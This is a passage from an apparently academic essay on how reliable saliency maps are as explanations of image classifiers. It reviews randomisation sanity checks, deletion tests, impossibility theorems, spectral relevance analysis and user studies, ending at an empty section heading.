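Adebayo and colleagues showed how misleading appearances can be by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. It would also draw a bright line around most moles, which are darker than the surrounding skin, and a dermatologist who expects the border to matter would find that picture convincing.

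### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. Up to a scaling factor, the map for one output is

map = Σⱼ Σᵢ h(vᵢⱼ) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·yⱼ > 0]

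Here yⱼ is the j-th small patch of the picture, wᵢ is the i-th filter, and vᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to the chosen output. The last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. Each term of the sum goes where its patch lies in the picture. For the plain gradient, h(v) is v. For guided backpropagation, h(v) is v when v is positive and 0 when v is negative.

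A filter responds to a patch when its numbers point in roughly the same direction as the patch's numbers, so the average of many random filters that respond to a patch looks like the patch. In the plain gradient, the weights v are negative as often as positive, so the filters' contributions mostly cancel and leave noise, as they should for a network that has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the remaining contributions all have the same sign and add up to something like the patch. Together, the patches form something like the original picture. This happens for every output, so the map for "malignant" would look the same as the map for "harmless".

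A trained network's early filters respond to some patterns and not to others, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, mostly its edges. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a version of VGG. When they kept the trained convolutional layers but gave the final layers random weights, the guided map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

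These results suggest that guided backpropagation does depend on the early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed this in *When Explanations Lie* by repeating the cascading test. They found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM unchanged even when the early layers were random. The original finding was therefore too strong. Guided backpropagation's maps depend on what the early layers have learned, but hardly at all on the later layers.

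This is still a serious fault, because the last layers use the patterns found by earlier layers to produce an answer. Two mole networks could differ only in their last layer, with one counting an irregular border as a sign of cancer and the other as a sign of health. Guided backpropagation would give almost the same map for both.

### Why positive-only rules lose the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in a larger family of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one output and passes it back through the network. Each node divides its share among the nodes that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Some versions of LRP, and several related methods, count only positive contributions. Passing a score back through one layer then amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole map is a product of such matrices:

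map = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · r

The vector r records how the score is divided at the output, and Zₖ contains the shares for layer k. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

An example with two nodes per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose in every layer, node A passes 0.7 of its score to the A below it and 0.3 to the B below it, while node B passes 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. The table tracks the scores from two opposite starting points.

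| Layers passed | Whole score starts at A | Whole score starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |

The gap between the two columns shrinks to three tenths of its size with every layer, so after a dozen layers the result is almost the same wherever the score started. Negative numbers prevent this. Changing the 0.4 to −0.4 makes the columns after three layers (0.10, 0.35) and (−0.46, −0.01), which point in quite different directions.

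Sixt and colleagues tested these methods on VGG-16, the deeper network ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. For the methods that converge in this way, the map for the correct class and the map for a randomly chosen class had an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, PatternAttribution and the most commonly used versions of LRP all failed. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass, was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM avoid the problem because they use the true gradient, and occlusion, LIME and SHAP avoid it because they use only the network's outputs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that every method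 it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

The fault may not matter for every purpose. Researchers had used a positive-only version of LRP to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues think this may be acceptable because simple local features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. They also suggest that the fault went unnoticed for so long because each standard test picture contains only one kind of object, so nobody saw that the maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph look alike.

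### Disputes over the randomisation test

Critics have challenged how Adebayo and colleagues ran their test, but not the principle that a map should depend on the network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three people who proposed integrated gradients. In that reply, Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients pass the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations are consistent with this, so the danger lies mostly in displaying absolute values.

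Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, only the digit could produce a response, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfect.

They therefore designed tasks where a trained network should respond to different things than a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. On both tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the trained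 network's map highlighted only the espresso.

Yona and Greenfeld present these results mainly as example maps for the reader to compare by eye, which is weaker evidence than similarity scores over many pictures. Even if the results hold generally, they do not show that guided backpropagation is free of the fault that Nie and Sixt found. A network trained only to name objects like the espresso can learn early filters that respond weakly to baboons, and guided backpropagation depends on those filters. The experiments compare a fully trained network with a fully random one, so they cannot show whether the map depends on the last layers.

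Binder and colleagues criticise the way the test measures similarity. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of the plain gradient's success in the test may come from its noise.

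Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, the layers above cannot use it, so the lake should stay dark on the map even when those layers are random. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that random weights make the less active of two groups of nodes contribute more. If one group is ten times as active as another of the same size, that chance is about 3 per cent at most. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output.

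Several of these critics had helped invent LRP, one of the methods the test had discredited, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their mathematical points are still sound. They accept that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but they object to ranking the methods that do respond by how much their maps change.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, so that noise in the map counts for less. This hurt the gradient methods most, but the overall effect was small: the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Their other version does not compare maps directly. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more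 disordered the map becomes:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

With this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. Random dots usually scored worst, as they should, though in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP scored slightly worse. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistent the tests were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test and both new versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, so we can't be very confident in any of the rankings.

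All ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the weights were random, and so passed the test in its simple pass-or-fail form. But a pass shows only that a map depends on the weights. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would also pass, because new weights would give new dots. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as evidence that a map is accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a new kind of interpretable image network, cites low similarity after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

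Scientists also need a finer comparison than one between trained and random networks, which test scores already distinguish. They want to know whether a trained mole network relies on the mole's outline or on something else, and a map could change completely under random weights but still be wrong about that.

### Removing what the map highlights

Other tests check more directly whether a map is faithful. In a deletion test, researchers remove parts of the picture in order, from the highest score to the lowest, and record the network's confidence in its answer at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the parts in the same order. With a faithful map, confidence should rise quickly and the area should be large.

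These tests can contradict the randomisation test. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is limited evidence for guided backpropagation, because in a photograph of a single object, any method that traces the object's edges will tend to pick out regions whose removal lowers the network's score. An edge detector might do well too.

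The result also depends on how researchers remove a region. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a network to sort breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans. Their network was a vision transformer, which cuts images into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from them. They removed patches by covering them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also by attention masking, which leaves the image alone but prevents the network from using the chosen patches. The table shows the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, for three methods and for removing patches in random order. Gradient attention rollout is made for transformers and follows how information from the patches flows through the layers.

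| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM did no better than random order, and even the best methods did only slightly better. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random order. The black patches were far darker than anything in the real scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think the network responded more to this unusual darkness than to the missing information. A researcher who had used only black patches could have concluded that none of these maps was very useful.

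Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the two best methods in nearly every version of the test, and the differences between them were too small to matter. This is good evidence for both methods on this network. However, the network classified only 57 per cent of the scans correctly, and it is unclear whether the ranking would be the same for a more accurate network.

Poolpol and colleagues also made a version of Grad-CAM that averages over the three possible diagnoses and ignores the signs of the gradients. With attention masking, this change raised the deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over random order therefore came from information about the particular diagnosis, which guided backpropagation loses.

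Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test, called remove and retrain, that avoids giving a network images unlike those it was trained on. The test deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training pictures and trains a new network on what is left. If the new network does badly, the reason should be that the missing pixels contained useful information, not that the gaps are unfamiliar. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several methods did about as well as choosing pixels at random. Sixt and colleagues note that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random. Some methods pass the test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports steep falls in accuracy for maps made by learning which parts of a picture to mask.

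But retraining changes what the test measures, because the new network may use different features from the old one. Suppose irregular borders and uneven colour usually occur together in malignant moles, and the original network relies only on borders. A perfectly faithful map would highlight the borders. After researchers remove them, a new network can learn to use colour and do just as well, so the map would fail the test. Poor results in this test are a reason for caution about integrated gradients, but they do not show that its maps misdescribe the original network.

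The most direct solution is to build a task where researchers already know what the network must rely on. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs are a simple example. The two objects appear in random positions and only one determines the label, so a network can do well only by responding to that object. In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object. Larger benchmarks such as SMERF and FunnyBirds also use artificial pictures, so that researchers can compare maps with a known or measured answer. However, a method may work on a simple artificial task and fail on real photographs, where the network can combine many more cues.

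### Which methods survive the objection

The objection is right about guided backpropagation, the fine detail in guided Grad-CAM, and the versions of LRP and related methods that count only positive contributions. Their maps can show which parts of a picture the early layers respond to, but not why a network answered "malignant" rather than "harmless", because the maps would look nearly the same for either answer. Later criticism of the randomisation test does not change this, since the mathematical explanation and the comparisons between classes do not depend on how the test measures similarity.

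Maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM depend on what the network has learned, as do those made with integrated gradients and gradient times input if the display keeps the signs. This was never in doubt for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Räz and Beisbart describe a saliency map as the gradient of the output with respect to the input. This is the plain gradient, which passed the tests they cite. Adebayo and colleagues' results therefore do not justify a general doubt about saliency maps, least of all about the kind Räz and Beisbart had in mind.

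Still, a map that survives this objection has only been shown to depend on the network in the right general way. The plain gradient can miss a feature that has saturated the network, as the previous section showed, and it does poorly in several deletion tests. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can also change a map greatly, even if the network's output stays the same. Grad-CAM has the best record in the experiments described here, but it shows only coarse regions, and its strongest results come from a single network.

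Sullivan's premise that maps show whether a network uses relevant features is therefore too broad, because it is false of some commonly used methods. It remains plausible for a method whose maps depend on the network's last layers and which has done well in deletion tests on that network, using more than one way of removing pixels. A scientist who has checked both has good reason to believe that the highlighted region mattered to the network's answer for that picture.

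## What maps of single images show about a network in general

A carefully checked map can show that the border of a mole mattered to the network's answer for one photograph, but Sullivan's argument concerns what the network relies on across all the photographs it classifies. Räz and Beisbart's first reason for doubt is that a map covers only one picture. They have in mind the plain gradient, which gives only a linear approximation of the network in a small neighbourhood of that picture. The approximation may be very different even for a picture that looks almost the same. They consider it unfeasible to generalise from a sample of maps, because a reliable generalisation may take a huge number of them, depending on how non-linear the network is.

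### How far one map reaches

A network of ReLU layers divides the space of possible pictures into regions and computes a separate linear function in each. The gradient gives the slope in one region, and the slope in the next region can be quite different. The space is also very large. Räz and Beisbart calculate that there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, even if every pixel is either black or white.

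*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a related limit for auditors who cannot run the model and see only a sample of its predictions and explanations. To check that an explanation fits the model in the region it is supposed to cover, they need the sample to include other inputs from that region. If a region contains one photograph in a million, a sample of a thousand photographs will almost never include a second one from it. The paper proves that auditors need more examples as the regions shrink, and notes that the regions are often exponentially small when there are many input features. A scientist who has the network can test the explanation on slightly altered copies of a photograph, so this limit matters more to outsiders.

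Räz and Beisbart's objection needs restating for other methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. "Linear near one point" describes the plain gradient, but these methods also use the network's behaviour far from the picture. They still reduce that behaviour to one number per feature, and the calculation leaves out most other pictures. Two networks can therefore get the same scores for one picture and treat another differently.

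Three functions of one input are enough to show this. Let x be how irregular a mole's border is, and let the output be the score for "malignant":

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 3)

h(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

| Function | Output at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 | Integrated gradient at x = 2 (baseline 0) | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| g | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
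| h | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The functions f and g are identical up to x = 3, so neither the gradient nor the integrated gradient at x = 2 can distinguish them. Beyond 3, g falls steeply, as a network's score might if the most irregular borders in its training pictures belonged to harmless warts. At x = 4, f is 4 and g is −1. A second map at x = 4 would reveal the difference, because the gradient there is 1 for f and −4 for g. A sample of maps can therefore distinguish the two functions only if it includes a mole with a very irregular border.

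### The impossibility theorems

The function h illustrates a more general problem, which *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves for all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the rise in the output from the baseline, or from the average output if there are many baselines. A method is linear if adding two models together also adds their scores. This is unrelated to Räz and Beisbart's point about linear approximations. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

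With only one feature, completeness determines the score, because that feature must account for the whole change in output. Both f and h are 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 2, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 2 for both functions. But a slightly more irregular border would raise the output of f and lower the output of h, so the score doesn't show whether the function is increasing or decreasing at that point.

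The theorems rest on two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input leaves its behaviour further away open, and neural networks easily satisfy this. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, so that there is room for the function to change in between. Now suppose the user wants to decide from the scores whether a more irregular border would raise the output. Whatever rule the user adopts,

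sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule correctly answers "yes" for the model on which it does worst, and specificity is the equivalent rate for "no". Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores gives a sensitivity and specificity of ½ each, which add up to 1, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The guarantee fails because the rule has to work for every model in the class, including very awkward ones. The theorems therefore don't show that maps of trained networks are no better than chance. A network would resemble h only if something in its training made it do so, but a user who has only the scores can't tell whether this has happened.

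The theorems do not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME or Grad-CAM, because these methods are not complete. The gradient does distinguish f from h. So this result does not apply to the kind of map that Räz and Beisbart had in mind, although such a map still cannot distinguish f from g.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they want to know about a model and then run it repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question. To find out whether irregular borders raise the score, for example, a researcher could redraw the borders of moles in many images and compare the network's scores.

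### Whether many maps do better

In one strict sense, a large collection of maps can be no more informative about a network than a single map. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's prediction alone did not rule out. If all we know about a function is that it is differentiable, its gradient at a point is never informative, because we can change the function's slope there by altering it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the point, without changing its predictions on any finite set of other inputs. We can do the same at a thousand points, so a thousand gradients are no more informative than one. They also proved a similar result for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth.

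Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, then

|f(x + d) − f(x) − f′(x)·d| ≤ β·d²/2

If a function has the value 2 and the slope 1 at x = 2, and β is 0.5, its value at x = 4 must lie between 3 and 5, so it cannot drop to −1 as g does. The proofs are for tabular data, but Günther and colleagues see a connection with images. Ordinary image networks often have noisy, uninterpretable gradients, while networks trained to withstand small changes to the input frequently have gradients that people can interpret.

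This definition of "informative" sets a very high standard, because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. By the same standard, 10,000 correct answers on a test set are uninformative, because whatever answers you choose for the next 10,000 pictures, some differentiable function gives both sets. Modellers still rely on test scores because they expect new pictures to resemble the old ones and accept conclusions that are only probably true. If researchers may generalise from test scores on these grounds, they may also generalise from maps, provided each map is sound and the sample is fair. Günther and colleagues leave the question of what maps make probable to future research.

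### Combining maps

The simplest way to combine maps is to average them, but this works badly for photographs because objects and their parts appear in different places. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises some ships mainly by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the network's maps highlights only the centre of the picture.

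Averaging is more natural for tables of data than for images, because a column always has the same meaning. Scientists in many fields average the absolute SHAP values of each feature and discard the features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that this is not safe. They constructed a function of two features, with all the data on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero for every data point, even though the output clearly depends on it. Computing SHAP values involves running the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and in this example the function's behaviour on those combinations cancels out the effect of the first feature.

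Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the table separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers the unusual combinations. They proved that a feature can be dropped if its SHAP values are zero across all such combinations. This would not work well for photographs, because shuffling every pixel separately across a collection of mole pictures would produce speckled images that look nothing like moles. A network's response to those images is a poor guide to how it classifies real ones.

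Lapuschkin and colleagues sort the maps into groups instead. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, starts by computing an LRP map for every picture of a class and shrinking the maps to the same small size. It then measures how similar each map is to the others. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a typical formula for the similarity of maps mᵢ and mⱼ:

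sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. Next, the method arranges the similarities in a matrix S and computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups there are. Each group of maps that resemble one another, but not the rest, adds an eigenvalue close to zero, and a jump follows after the last of these. For example, take four maps that form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.01 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, 1.98 and 1.98, and the jump after the second one reveals the two groups. A person then looks at the maps in each group and works out what they have in common. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method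 by plotting the maps as points on a plane, with similar maps close together, for a person to inspect.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects and animals. For pictures of horses, they found four groups of maps. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. In the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, it responded to a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

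They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag from horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's response, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Direct tests like these, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, are much stronger evidence than the maps alone.

The horse case is weaker support for combining maps of deep networks than it may seem. The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older method, and the tag was already visible in individual maps. A deep network trained for the same task responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

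That deep network had a different fault, which is better evidence for the method. It accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at their borders, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected individual maps for all 20 classes, and found it only after grouping the maps. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed considerably.

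### What the sample must include

Delzer and Bender explain that a few good maps cannot show that a network avoids a bad cue, because the cue may be absent from those pictures. They trained a network on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all the other digits white. Spectral relevance analysis sorted the maps of the zeros into two clear groups, one where the network used the colour and one where it used the shape. A person who saw only maps of white zeros would have concluded that the network recognises zeros by their shape.

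The number of maps a researcher needs therefore depends on how common the cue is. If a share p of the pictures contains it, the chance that a random sample of n pictures includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of pictures with the cue | Maps needed for a 95 per cent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

All of these numbers are far smaller than 10²³⁶. Software can easily draw 3,000 maps, so Räz and Beisbart's objection is too pessimistic about finding out which cues a network commonly uses on ordinary pictures. The objection is much stronger if the aim is to know the network's whole function, including its behaviour on strange or very rare inputs.

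The calculation assumes that the sample is random and comes from the same source as the pictures the network will later classify. A thousand maps from one clinic are little evidence of how the network will classify photographs from another clinic with a different camera. The calculation also assumes that the network treats similar pictures in similar ways, so that a map of one is a fair guide to the others. Finally, it assumes that whenever the network uses the cue, the map shows it in a form that a person or a grouping method can recognise.

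The last assumption often fails in harder cases. Delzer and Bender tested spectral relevance analysis on several image datasets in which a misleading cue accompanied the right answer in all but a few images. They report that the method performed poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where data are often scarce and the exceptions are the patients for whom the network is most likely to be wrong.

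Sullivan's argument can survive Räz and Beisbart's first reason, but only with a more modest premise. A scientist who takes a large random sample of maps, sorts them into groups and follows up with edited pictures can have good grounds for saying that a network usually relies on the borders of moles. Sullivan's example of looking at saliency maps to see whether the network has picked up relevant features mentions none of these steps, and a handful of maps would not be enough.

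### Whether maps help people predict a network

If maps give people general knowledge of a network, people who have seen maps should better predict its answers for new pictures. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 participants who had technical backgrounds. Each participant predicted whether a version of VGG would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. With each photograph, they saw 12 similar examples and the network's answers: six where it had correctly found the animal, three where it had missed it, and three where it had reported an animal that was not there. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph. Independently of this, half of the participants saw the network's numerical scores for the examples. Participants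 earned £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

People who saw maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The numerical scores made no significant difference.

All the groups found it hard to predict the network's mistakes. On average, participants predicted the network's answer correctly for 79.4 per cent of the photographs where it correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9 per cent of those where it reported an animal that was not there and 36.7 per cent of those where it missed one. They expected the network to be correct about two thirds of the time, but it was correct for only six of the 14 photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues included no photographs where the network correctly found no animal, so a participant who always answered that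 it would detect one would have been right for 10 of the 14, or 71 per cent, which is better than the group with maps did.

The maps did change what people noticed. For participants who saw maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they thought the network was using were parts of the animal or objects close to it. For those who did not see maps, the figure was 54.6 per cent, and they more often mentioned the background, colour or image quality. A map can draw attention to a real feature without improving predictions much, because participants still had to guess how much an ear or a leg mattered in a new position, and what would happen if it was missing.

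The study used one network, one method, two kinds of animal and only 12 examples at a time, so it does not show what an expert could learn from thousands of maps in well-chosen groups. It is a fairer test of what people ordinarily do, which is look at a few maps and form an impression.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) describe two from 2022. In one, Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of one classifier but not of two others. In the other, people with Grad-CAM maps did better than chance. In their own experiment, 166 participants used maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation to judge how accurate a classifier was and which pictures it would get right. Grad-CAM helped them most. Participants' trust in the classifier and satisfaction with the maps did not differ between methods, so neither indicated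 which maps were useful. Guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical measures of map quality, even though its maps depend very little on the network's last layers.

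## From highlighted regions to the features a network uses

A large random sample of maps might show that the mole network usually relies on the edges of moles. A dermatologist would then want to know which feature of the edges matters. It could be the irregular outline, the colour, the texture of the skin, or just the sharp change from dark to light, all of which occupy the same pixels. Researchers often say that a map shows where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

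### Where and what

Two functions of two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the gap:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂|

Each x is the darkness of a pixel, with 0 for pale skin and 1 for the mole. The function f measures how dark the patch is, while g is a simple edge detector. At the boundary of the mole, where the pixels are (1, 0), both functions output 1. With pale skin as the baseline, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give the scores (1, 0) for both functions. But inside the mole, where the pixels are (1, 1), f rises to 2 and g falls to 0. The plain gradient at the boundary is (1, 1) for f and (1, −1) for g, so it distinguishes them only if the display keeps the signs.

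Real features cover many pixels and overlap. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that identified a bird as a northern flicker. The saliency map was brightest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. The network's maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species, so they did little to explain how it told species apart.

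Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives a similar example, in which a map of an eagle highlights the beak, the eyes and the boundary between the white head and the dark body. Duede argues that this map does not justify concluding that the network has learned "beak", "eyes" and "white head" and uses them to recognise eagles, because many other accounts of the network fit the same map. The network might use a statistical pattern in those pixels that is unrelated to beaks. Units that stay inactive might matter as much as active ones, since the absence of one feature can be evidence for another class. Duede also points out that changes too small for a person to see can make a network confidently give a wrong answer, which would be surprising if it recognised eagles by their beaks as people do.

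Duede mainly asks whether the parts of a network represent parts of the world, and he accepts that maps may show which regions of the input affect a network's accuracy. His argument is strongest against people who only look at maps. A researcher can rule out some of the competing accounts by changing the beak's colour and shape separately.

### Testing claims about game-playing networks

Researchers often skip such experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a network, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards, often in old Atari video games. Eleven of the papers used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with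 any further experiment. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that such claims follow a standard form, stating which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and how it behaves as a result. They tested three claims of this form with Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move any object. They changed the game itself because blurring or masking pixels can produce screens that never occur in the game, and a network may respond to those unpredictably. For each claim, they made three kinds of saliency map, one using gradients, one blurring small regions and one masking whole objects.

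The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball to the bricks at the top. Saliency maps can be bright at the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways, expecting the bright region to follow the tunnel if the interpretation was right. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The maps are therefore not good evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel, but it may still aim there, since the study did not measure where the agent sent the ball.

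The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to 0 at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned fewer points after these changes, usually because it died early, and how many fewer depended on the change. The displayed score stayed almost equally bright on the maps throughout. The maps correctly indicated that the displayed score mattered, but they could not show how the agent used it.

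The third claim, based on saliency maps, was that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, because the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and salience for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, so this test did not show the pattern either.

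Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them. They tested a small sample, three claims about two games, and picked behaviours that were popular or looked unusual. Their survey is stronger evidence of a general problem, since 43 of the 46 published claims had no support beyond the maps.

### When maps help people predict a network

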